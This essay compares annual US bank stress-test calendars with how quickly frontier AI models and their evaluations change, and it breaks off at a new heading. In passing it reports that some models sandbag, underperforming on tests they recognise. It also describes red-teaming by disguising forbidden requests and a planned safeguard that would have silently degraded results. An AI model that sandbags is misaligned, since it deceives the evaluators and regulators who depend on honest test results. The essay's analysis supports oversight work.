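# The timing of AI model testing compared with annual bank stress tests

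## What a bank stress test and an AI model evaluation are

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's estimate of how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards withstand misuse. Both are meant to reveal failures before they happen, and each result describes a bank or model as it was on a particular date. Regulators test the largest US banks every year, and the result normally sets a capital requirement for a year or more. AI developers test a model around its release, then alter or replace it within weeks or months. A regulator who wanted dependable results on AI systems would therefore have to decide when to test, what should trigger a new test, and how long to rely on an old one.

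### The bank test

US regulators ran the first of these tests in early 2009, during the financial crisis, on 19 of the country's largest financial institutions, and published each one's results. According to Informa Connect, the institutions were short a total of $75 billion in capital. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise the capital it needed from private investors.

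Until then, supervisors had examined banks' balance sheets and risk management as they stood at a point in time, Greg Feldberg (2024), a Federal Reserve analyst during the crisis, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The stress test added a forward-looking assessment. The Federal Reserve later made the test annual and tied large banks' minimum capital requirements to it. Tarullo (2024), a former Federal Reserve governor, ranks this step among the most important innovations in bank regulation to follow the crisis.

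A bank funds itself with deposits, borrowing and equity. The equity is called capital, and losses reduce it first. Regulators pay most attention to common equity tier 1, or CET1, which consists mainly of common shares and retained profits. They divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other holdings, with the riskier ones counted more heavily) to get the CET1 ratio. A bank with $12.80 of CET1 for every $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12.8 percent.

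The legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for a Microsoft research programme, explains that the regulator writes a scenario, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator runs both through its own models. The data show the bank's balance sheet on a single date, called the jump-off date, which was the end of 2025 for the 2026 test. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, a recession raises unemployment by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent and cuts output by 4.6 percent from peak to trough, while prices fall 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares. The models project each bank's losses on loans and securities up to the first quarter of 2028, along with its income, since banks still collect interest in a recession.

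A bank stress test projects the path of the capital ratio, and the most important figure is its lowest point. In 2026 the Federal Reserve tested 32 banks and projected losses of nearly $708 billion. In the projection, their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent and ended at 12.7 percent. The regulatory minimum is 4.5 percent. The ratio fell by only 1.6 points because the banks' income offset much of the loss.

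The Federal Reserve normally uses each bank's projected fall in capital to set that bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. The buffer is never less than 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The 2026 result is an exception because the Board voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considers public comment on its models. A bank that falls short usually has to rebuild its capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases. Banks also use internal tools to run their own stress tests, which Judge values mainly for what they tell a supervisor about the quality of a bank's risk management.

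Comparing one year's result with the next requires care because the banks' balance sheets and the scenario both change. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests, the Federal Reserve barely changed its models, but the banks' loan balances grew by around 10 percent and the scenario became harsher on commercial property and milder on output. Larger loan balances and harsher price assumptions raised projected losses, while stronger interest income helped offset them. The regulator could publish a breakdown of these effects because it holds the data and owns the models. Some of the year-to-year change is deliberate. Tarullo quotes a 2019 warning from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that tests which never evolve risk becoming a compliance exercise and making supervisors and banks complacent.

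### The AI test

Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), a series of interviews and articles, uses the International AI Safety Report 2025's definition of AI evaluations: "systematic assessments of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts", carried out before or after release. Most of the evaluations a regulator would care about are capability tests or safeguard tests. The regulator would mainly be concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

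A capability test measures what a model can do when an evaluator works hard to get its best performance. The evaluator might give it software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find and exploit the flaw, or set it problems that a person making a biological weapon would have to solve. *From Principles to Rules (2024)*, a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, treats elicitation (the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that draw a skill out) as crucial because it can significantly raise the capabilities an evaluator observes. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Pranav Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper that applies bank capital rules to AI, notes that some frontier models also perform below their ability on tests that they recognise as tests, which researchers call sandbagging. For both reasons,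 the result of a capability test is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In a safeguard test, testers assume the model could help with an attack and check whether a hostile user could get that help despite the filters, the monitoring and the model's trained refusals. This is usually called red-teaming, and testers do it by trying to break in as such a user would, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. The result depends on the protections in place at the time of the test. If a developer later loosens a filter because it blocked too many legitimate questions, the earlier result no longer applies, even though the model's skills are unchanged.

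Developers usually report both kinds of test in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. System cards are AI's closest equivalent to the Federal Reserve's annual stress test results, but they differ in a major way because the company selling the model writes them.

Developers also do most of the testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes that companies first share their own results with the regulator, and that independent bodies gradually take on tests of their own, including some during training. Regulators could eventually use that evidence to decide whether to allow a release. Parts of this system already exist. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Britain has a government body, now called the AI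 Security Institute, whose first "core function" is to develop and conduct evaluations of advanced AI systems, according to *Certified Safe (2024)*. Mehta writes that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has focused its evaluations since 2025 on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Private and academic evaluators work alongside these institutes.

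How much an outsider can learn depends on access. A bank has to give its supervisor the data for the test. An outside AI evaluator often gets less access than the developer's own testers, and sometimes can only send the model questions and read the replies. Mehta proposes weighting testing hours by access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count as 1, an hour with permission to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour of plain question-and-answer access as 0.2. Mehta acknowledges that the numbers are placeholders, but the ordering seems right, so two evaluations with the same number of testing hours can deserve very different levels of trust.

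### What there is to test

An AI product has several layers. The lowest is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, and a company can serve several checkpoints under the same product name. The initial large training run produces a model with broad knowledge but inconsistent behaviour. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, and each round produces new weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which either the developer or a customer can do.

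The harness is the software around the weights that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Depending on the harness, the same model may be limited to writing text or able to search the web, run programs and work through a long task by itself. Developers can also add safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of accounts. A developer can change the harness or the safeguards without further training, so the system people use may differ between two dates even if the weights are identical.

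Evaluators have focused mostly on the model itself. Amanda Craig Deckard, who directs public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, argues in the closing episode of the Microsoft series that good practice for testing whole systems is even less developed than for testing models. Yet the setting in which people use a model often changes the risk, she says, and she wants both models and whole systems tested.

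Mehta has a formula that shows how far the setting can matter. It estimates the damage that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", is calculated by multiplying the effective computing power used to train a model (C) by the model's autonomy (A) and reach (R). A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system and the most widely deployed model in the industry. In a hypothetical case, a developer connects a model in an isolated research environment to a set of products, raising its reach from 0.02 to 0.4. Its ECAR rises twentyfold, although its weights haven't changed. Mehta proposes that a government coordinator recalculate ECAR whenever a system's reach changes, and that R have a minimum value for very capable models so that isolation alone never makes one count as harmless. Nobody has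 calibrated the formula, and multiplying three rough estimates compounds their errors. Mehta responds that risk-weighted assets are also estimates, and that bank regulators have still found them useful.

### A continuing institution and a changing product

Timing matters differently for the two tests because a bank is a continuing institution that a regulator examines as of a particular date, while an AI model is a product that its developer alters and replaces. Ten percent growth in loans over a year is enough to affect a stress-test result, but the bank still has much the same business and many of the same loans at the end of that year, so an old stress test describes an earlier state of a bank that still exists. An old AI evaluation may concern a checkpoint that nobody can use any more, while its successor, perhaps under the same name, has different skills and safeguards.

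This explains why annual testing can work for banks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends annual tests for the largest and most complex banks and a test every other year for the next tier, reasoning that more testing is often better but costs something. The contrast with AI is one of degree, because banks can also change quickly when they merge or grow very fast. Some AI models also remain in use unchanged. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, people can keep using copies of that exact model for years.

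### Earlier comparisons

*Towards Self-Regulating AI (2020)* observed that banks' traditional capital models faced standard, industry-wide stress tests, while most AI models in financial services had nothing comparable. It also noted that development teams were imitating parts of a stress test with a few theoretical scenarios. The paper covered the AI that banks use and was published years before today's general-purpose models.

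Judge's case study is part of a broader Microsoft effort, which in December 2024 gathered experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines, nuclear energy and banking, to see what AI testing could learn from them. Microsoft's overview of the results, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, contrasts fields that insist on strict tests before a product reaches the market with more adaptive ones, and places bank stress testing in the second group. According to the overview, testing in the adaptive fields may serve more to produce insight about risk than to trigger enforcement. This description fits banks only partly, because a test that sets a capital requirement has direct legal consequences, and Judge describes regulators making weak banks forgo payments to shareholders. The contrast holds better for market entry, since nobody has to pass a supervisory stress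 test to open a bank. The test always concerns a firm already in business, so it offers little guidance on the decision that most occupies AI developers, whether to release a model at all.

Judge's observation most applicable to AI is that regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the fallout. She considers the Treasury's $700 billion critical to the rigour and credibility of the 2009 test. Most banks ended up needing no further public money. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a 2025 speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that most were able to raise capital from the markets. But taxpayers already had stakes totalling just under $190 billion in 18 of the 19 institutions, and more public money was on offer. An AI regulator has no fund that would make a dangerous model safe, so the equivalent would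 be the authority and the technical means to have a developer restrict or withdraw a model quickly. If Judge's reasoning applies to AI, a regulator would want both in place before it set a date for its first test.

Mehta addresses timing most directly, translating bank buffers into operational limits for AI systems, such as tighter isolation, fewer tools or a slower rollout. Mehta would base these limits on measurements over a recent window. The window should match the time AI capabilities take to double, which Mehta puts at "weeks to a few quarters", compared with banking's multi-year cycles. A dangerous result on a capability test could tighten the limits immediately. Mehta proposes the scheme as a voluntary pilot, which has not yet run, and only for systems that developers use internally.

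## The yearly calendar of bank stress tests

A large US bank's stress capital buffer takes effect nine months after the date of the balance sheet it is based on, and then applies for a year. The Federal Reserve spent much of 2025 and 2026 revising that timetable. Its changes give the public a say in the test and make banks' requirements steadier, but they also base each buffer on older data.

### From balance sheet to buffer

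The 2026 test followed the established calendar, which starts on 31 December, the jump-off date. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets report their loans, securities and income as of that day. The Federal Reserve publishes the final scenarios by mid-February. In early April each bank submits a capital plan with its own forecast of income and losses and its planned dividends and share repurchases. The Federal Reserve publishes the test results by the end of June and confirms each bank's requirement by the end of August. In 2025 it announced the final figures on 29 August (Federal Reserve, 2025). The new buffer takes effect on 1 October.

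A bank can contest its stress capital requirement. Morgan Stanley did so in 2025, and the Federal Reserve reduced the bank's requirement, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*.

The formula for the buffer is:

Buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (S − L) + D

S is the bank's CET1 ratio at the start of the test and L is the lowest ratio in the projection, so S − L is the fall in capital. D is four quarters of planned common dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The formula includes D because a bank may well keep paying dividends early in a recession.

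If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 percent to 8.6 percent in the test and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, its buffer is 3.4 + 0.5 = 3.9 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum brings its requirement to 8.4 percent, and the very largest banks also have a surcharge. A second bank, whose ratio falls by only 1.6 points and which plans the same dividends, gets 2.1 percent from the formula, so the 2.5 percent floor applies. A slightly better or worse result the next year would not change the second bank's buffer. When a bank's formula result is well below the floor, the date of the test makes little difference to its requirement.

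### Two-year cycles

Only the largest US banks have to take the test every year. Most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets take it in even years. Of the 32 banks in the 2026 test, 22 had also taken the 2025 test, according to Risk.net's *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* (DFAST stands for Dodd-Frank Act stress test). In an odd year, the Federal Reserve normally keeps a smaller bank's S − L from the previous test and updates only D.

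A smaller bank can volunteer for a test in an odd-numbered year, but it has little reason to unless it expects a better result. An AI regulator would face the same bias if it let developers decide when to retest a model.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the EU-wide stress test, which covers all its banks every two years. The 2025 test covered 64 banks, started from their balance sheets at the end of 2024 and projected three years ahead. The EBA published the results at the start of August. Supervisors use them to set guidance on how much capital each bank should hold above its binding requirements. If that guidance takes effect the following January and lasts until guidance from the next test replaces it, the balance sheets behind it are 12 months old at the start and 36 months old at the end.

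The Bank of England used to run a full test of the largest British banks every year, with interruptions during the pandemic. It moved to a two-year cycle with the 2025 test. In the years between, it can run lighter exercises using its own models, or explore a specific risk without setting capital requirements. This arrangement is probably more useful to an AI regulator than the two-year interval, because it separates the full test from lighter checks that the Bank can run in response to events.

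### The 2025 proposals and the 2026 rules

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve finalised two rules meant to make its stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Board had proposed the rules in April and October 2025, and approved them by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

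Under the first rule, the Federal Reserve will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's (2025) summary of the proposed procedure, the Federal Reserve would publish full documentation of its models by 15 May of the test year and respond to comments on a material change before using it. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average by at least 0.1.

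The final rule also settles the models for the 2027 test and changes the treatment of banks with large trading books, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report. Those banks will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the larger loss. Using two shocks makes it harder for a bank to prepare for one particular set of price movements.

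In October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed moving the jump-off date, the day on which a bank's balance sheet is measured for the test, from 31 December to 30 September to allow time for public comment on the scenarios. Under the December date, a bank could read a proposed scenario before its balance sheet was measured. This was possible in the 2026 cycle, when the Federal Reserve proposed its scenarios in October 2025 and used balance sheets from the end of December. A bank that saw a steep fall in commercial property prices in the proposed scenario had more than two months to sell property loans or insure itself against losses on them. With a September date, the Federal Reserve would publish the scenario after the balance sheet was fixed.

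The April 2025 proposal would also delay the start of the buffer from 1 October to 1 January. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the delay would give banks more time to adjust to a new requirement.

The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, and TNOnline reports that they adjust the test calendar. Neither TNOnline nor *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Bao Yilong's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the new dates. The ages calculated below for the new calendar therefore assume the proposed dates of 30 September and 1 January.

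### Averaging two years

The second rule changes the formula so that the Federal Reserve will average a bank's results from the last two annual tests if the bank took part in both. Averaging will start in 2028, TNOnline reports, so that the calculation uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on. The first average should therefore combine the 2027 and 2028 tests.

The Federal Reserve expects its changes, taken together, to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50 percent without materially affecting their total. A little algebra shows where a figure of that size could come from. Call the fall in a bank's capital ratio x, with a subscript for the year. Without averaging, the buffer changes each year by xₜ − xₜ₋₁ (ignoring dividends and the floor). With averaging, the middle year appears in both the old average and the new one and cancels out, which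 leaves:

Change in buffer = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂) / 2

If a bank's results vary at random around a stable level, averaging typically halves the yearly change in its buffer. But if the bank is becoming steadily riskier, averaging doesn't reduce the yearly change, and the buffer trails the bank's latest result by half of one year's increase. If AI capabilities double every few weeks to a few quarters, as Mehta estimates, a two-year average of AI test results would give half its weight to models much weaker than the current one.

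Averaging each year's result with the previous one would have made recent bank results vary less. The combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, according to PwC (2026), then by 1.8 points in 2025 and 1.6 points in 2026. Averaging gives falls of 2.3 points for 2025 and 1.7 for 2026, which reduces the largest yearly change from 1.0 to 0.6 points. These figures are only a rough guide because the tests covered different groups of banks. Averaging also keeps a harsh result in the calculation for longer. Risk.net found that 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 would have had a larger measured fall in capital if the averaging rule had already been in force.

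### The 2026 freeze

The Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 test did not set new ones. Risk.net called this the first freeze since the buffer was introduced (*DFAST 2026 softens again, but SCB freeze blocks capital gains*).

Banks that take the test every year therefore still have a buffer based on the 2025 test, which used balance sheets from the end of 2024. Smaller banks that skipped the 2025 test have a buffer based on the 2024 test, which used balance sheets from the end of 2023. The Federal Reserve has newer results for both groups, so the requirements it enforces are based on much older data than it now has.

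The freeze probably did little harm to safety in the short run. Risk.net expected it to keep banks from getting the lower buffers that a milder 2026 scenario might have brought, which suggests that the old buffers were, on the whole, higher than the new test would have required. But an individual bank that had taken on more risk since its last test would have kept a buffer that was too low.

### How old the data get

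Under the old calendar, a buffer takes effect on 1 October, nine months after the jump-off date of 31 December, and applies for a year, so its data are 21 months old when it ends. Under the proposed calendar, the jump-off date would be 30 September and the buffer would take effect 15 months later, on 1 January. A test run in 2029, for example, would use balance sheets from September 2028 and set a buffer for 2030.

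| Buffer | Age of data at the start (months) | Age of data at the end (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Old calendar, bank tested every year | 9 | 21 |
| Old calendar, bank tested every other year | 9 | 33 |
| Proposed calendar, newer of the two averaged tests | 15 | 27 |
| Proposed calendar, older of the two averaged tests | 27 | 39 |
| Frozen buffer from the 2025 test | 9 | 33 to 36 |
| Frozen buffer from the 2024 test | 9 | 45 to 48 |

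The ranges for the frozen buffers assume that new buffers replace them on 1 October 2027 or 1 January 2028. The averaged buffer gives equal weight to its two tests, so its data will be 21 months old on average when it starts and 33 months old when it ends. That is a year older than under the old calendar. Six months of the increase come from the new dates and six from averaging.

### Why banks and regulators accept old data

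Old data remain usable because a bank's business changes gradually, even in a year like 2025, when loan balances grew by about 10 percent. The Federal Reserve relies on the same continuity when it projects that each bank's assets will stay roughly constant through more than two years of recession.

The buffer also adjusts as the bank grows, because it is a percentage of current risk-weighted assets. A larger bank must hold more capital even without a new test. With a total requirement of 8 percent, a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs $40 billion of CET1. If those assets grow by 10 percent, it needs $44 billion. An old percentage can still be wrong if the bank's business changes in a way that risk weights miss, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed. But ordinary growth, the most common change, doesn't make the requirement obsolete. AI evaluations have no comparable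 adjustment, so a score from last year's model doesn't rise when the developer gives its successor more computing power or better tools.

Banks want a requirement they can plan around. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, one percentage point on the buffer equals $5 billion of capital. A bank that can't predict its next buffer may hold extra capital as a precaution, or cut its dividend at short notice. In a joint statement that Bao quotes, two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, welcomed the final rules and argued that openness and public participation would make the test more accurate and let banks plan their capital more prudently. Trade groups had sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for more transparency and a greater role in setting the rules, and they dropped the case after the Board finalised its changes, according to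 Hill's *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (2026).

### The dispute over the new calendar

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the changes long overdue. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she said the old test had too little transparency, volatile results and no proper appeals process. She acknowledged that the threat of litigation had prompted the reforms, but argued that public comment would make the test fairer and more reliable. Bao reports that when the Board adopted the final rules, Bowman said the public would have more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks actually take.

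Governor Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post before her, cast the only vote against the final rules. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that disclosing the test's details would allow banks to game it and turn it into an "ossified exercise" that offered "illusory comfort". He also expected the published models to be less conservative, and capital requirements to fall as a result. The Federal Reserve estimates that total requirements will barely change. The results from 2027 onwards should show which forecast was better, although they would also look reassuring if banks had learned to game the test.

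The freeze gave some early support to Barr's prediction that the tests would stagnate if the models went through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026), who had opposed the comment process for that reason, described keeping buffers at "outdated levels" as an example of this stagnation. He wanted to calculate new buffers from the 2026 test. Governor Lisa Cook considered the freeze necessary to preserve the test's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Both positions are reasonable. The delay did result from the consultation, as Barr says, but it may be a one-time effect of opening the models to comment for the first time. If the Federal Reserve sets new buffers in 2027 as planned, the claim that the tests are stagnating will be harder to defend.

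There is also evidence for Bowman's complaint about volatility. The combined fall in capital was one percentage point smaller in the 2025 test than in the 2024 test, and a year's change in the banks probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Risk.net describes the 2025 scenario as relatively lenient and says that it led to record reductions in buffers. A bank could reasonably object to a requirement that depends so much on the regulator's choice of recession. Averaging reduces the effect of that choice, but it also reduces the effect of real changes in the bank's condition.

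In September 2025, Barr instead called for separating stress tests from capital requirements altogether, Banking Dive reports. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, takes a similar view in Bao's report. He would use the test flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make banks correct problems.

Much of the slowness in the new calendar comes from the test setting a binding requirement, which lets banks demand notice of the scenario, a chance to comment on the models, a right of appeal and time to adjust. A test without a binding requirement needs fewer of these steps, and a supervisor could change or repeat it at short notice, but would need some other power to make a weak bank act on the result. An AI regulator would face the same choice with far less time. If a failed evaluation automatically blocked or restricted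 a model, developers would have strong grounds to ask for the same protections, and a process as long as the banks' could easily outlast the model under test.

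## How often AI models change and how far test results move

Since early 2024, a new AI model has taken the lead in general capability about every seven weeks. Developers also change models between launches, often without renaming them. Most of these changes barely affect a broad capability score, but some have greatly affected a particular skill or the model's behaviour. A regulator can't tell from the product's name which kind of change has occurred.

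### The pace of new models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so the index draws on more than three dozen. Epoch AI scores a model once it has results on at least four of them.

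The method treats benchmarks as exams of unknown difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Fitting the equation to all the results at once gives every model a value of C, even models that share few benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

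OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI found. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*.

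The count of seventeen changes of leader overstates how volatile the field was. In eight of them, one OpenAI model replaced another. Some margins were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although the 90 percent interval around its score was more than three points wide. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 0.3 points behind it in another.

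The trend in scores is more reliable than the ranking of the top models. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model improved by about 6 points a year.

### One bank cycle

The table sets the 2026 stress-test calendar beside the model that led the index on each date.

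| Date | Normal step in the bank test | Leading model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Jump-off date | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| Mid-February 2026 | Final scenarios | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| Early April | Banks' capital plans | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| End of June | Results | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| End of August | Requirements confirmed | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| 1 October | New buffer takes effect | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

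GPT-5.5 Pro also led for nearly seven weeks in the spring, between two of these dates. That makes at least five new records in the nine months between the jump-off date and the start of the buffer, or seven if GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are counted separately from the Pro versions released on the same days. The best score rose by 12 points in that time. Models without extended reasoning took almost two years to gain about as much, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

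On 30 September 2026, the last day they applied, the largest US banks' buffers were still based on balance sheets from 31 December 2024. The leading AI model at the end of 2024 was o1, which scored 142.7, about 24 points below GPT-6 Astra. An AI regulator relying on equally old data would have had test results for models that predated nearly everything the companies it regulated were selling in September 2026.

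The lead kept changing in the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. GPT-6 Astra, which led on the date the banks' new buffers would normally have taken effect, had a successor within seven weeks.

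The tests change too. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index in the meantime, so the drop doesn't mean the model was worse. A regulator that replaced its tests as often would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while to keep results comparable.

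The International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment for governments, had an interim update nine months after its first edition because an annual cycle was too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain the decision in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In those nine months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent. They add that recent gains came largely without bigger training runs. The size of a developer's latest training run is therefore a poor guide to whether an old test result still holds.

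### What can change under one name

The index follows new models. A regulator also has to deal with changes to models that people already use.

| What changes | Who can change it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Developer | Any skill or behaviour, because the weights differ |
| Post-training | Developer | Tone, refusals and specific skills, through a new checkpoint |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message | Developer or business customer | Tone, and which requests the model will help with |
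| Tools and the rest of the harness | Developer or customer | Which actions the model can take, and how long a task it can manage |
| Reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers | Developer or user | Accuracy on hard problems, and cost |
| Safeguards | Developer | Which requests get an answer, and sometimes which model gives it |
| Fine-tuning | Developer or customer | A specialist skill, and sometimes behaviour unrelated to it |

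Several of these models are available in different versions or settings on the same day. Epoch AI's records list Claude Opus 4.6 at five settings, from no extended reasoning to the maximum, under a single index score. They also list pre-release and release versions of GPT-5.5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro in both the web app and the interface that programmers use. Users of Claude Opus 5 can choose among five levels of effort, with "high" as the default, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A regulator could reasonably test at the maximum, since a determined attacker would use it, but the result might reveal little about how the model behaves for most users.

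Safeguards can also change which model is being tested. Claude Fable 5 has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in Anthropic's own apps a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers who used the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside evaluators therefore had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would receive. Artificial Analysis chose the second and found that Opus 4.8 handled about 8 percent of its tasks. Anthropic said that under 5 percent of user sessions were affected. Both figures could be right, since a benchmark probably contains more suspicious-looking technical problems than ordinary use does.

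Anthropic has since adjusted the filters, and Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the results of a capability test on one should largely apply to the other, but the results of a safeguard test wouldn't apply at all.

Fallbacks still affect published comparisons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra's score on all 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam with Fable 5.2's score on only 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because a fallback model stepped in on them. Those nine tasks are 7 percent of the test, so including them could widen or narrow the 5.5-point gap between the models by several points, depending on how they are scored. The two models also ran at differently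 named effort settings.

An evaluator can see a refusal or a fallback if the developer reports it. Anthropic had planned another safeguard for Fable 5 that would have quietly reduced the model's performance for people trying to use it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan after objections, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. An outside tester who triggered that safeguard would have recorded a low score with no way of knowing why. This is a strong reason to require developers to tell a regulator about every safeguard that can affect a test, including those they keep from users.

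### Two checkpoints and two harnesses

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, on a simulated company network. The earlier checkpoint completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten runs, and the later one did so in six of ten.

Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to be sure that the success rate really doubled. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the later checkpoint would have at least six of those successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. To reliably detect a true difference between 30 and 60 percent (with 80 percent power, at the usual 5 percent significance level), an evaluator would need around 40 runs of each checkpoint, which could be expensive for a task of this length. The uncertainty matters a great deal if a rule depends on the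 success rate, but less if the regulator only wants to know whether the model can carry out such an attack at all, because the earlier checkpoint's three successes already showed that it can.

Changing the harness can move a score even further. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently it learns what to do. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation published two scores for it. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long task. OpenAI advertised 98.6 percent. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* relays the caveat that testers configure models differently,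 such as by giving some persistent memory, which affects the results.

The gap between the harnesses is 37 points, with no change in the weights. Claude Opus 5 had led the same benchmark in July with about 30 percent, so the choice of harness made at least as much difference as the move from the previous leader to Astra. The standard harness is the fairer way to rank models, but the higher figure is the better estimate for a regulator worried about dangerous skills, since anyone able to build or rent the better harness gets the extra performance. An old result can also become too low without any change to the model, because somebody has written better software around it.

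### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

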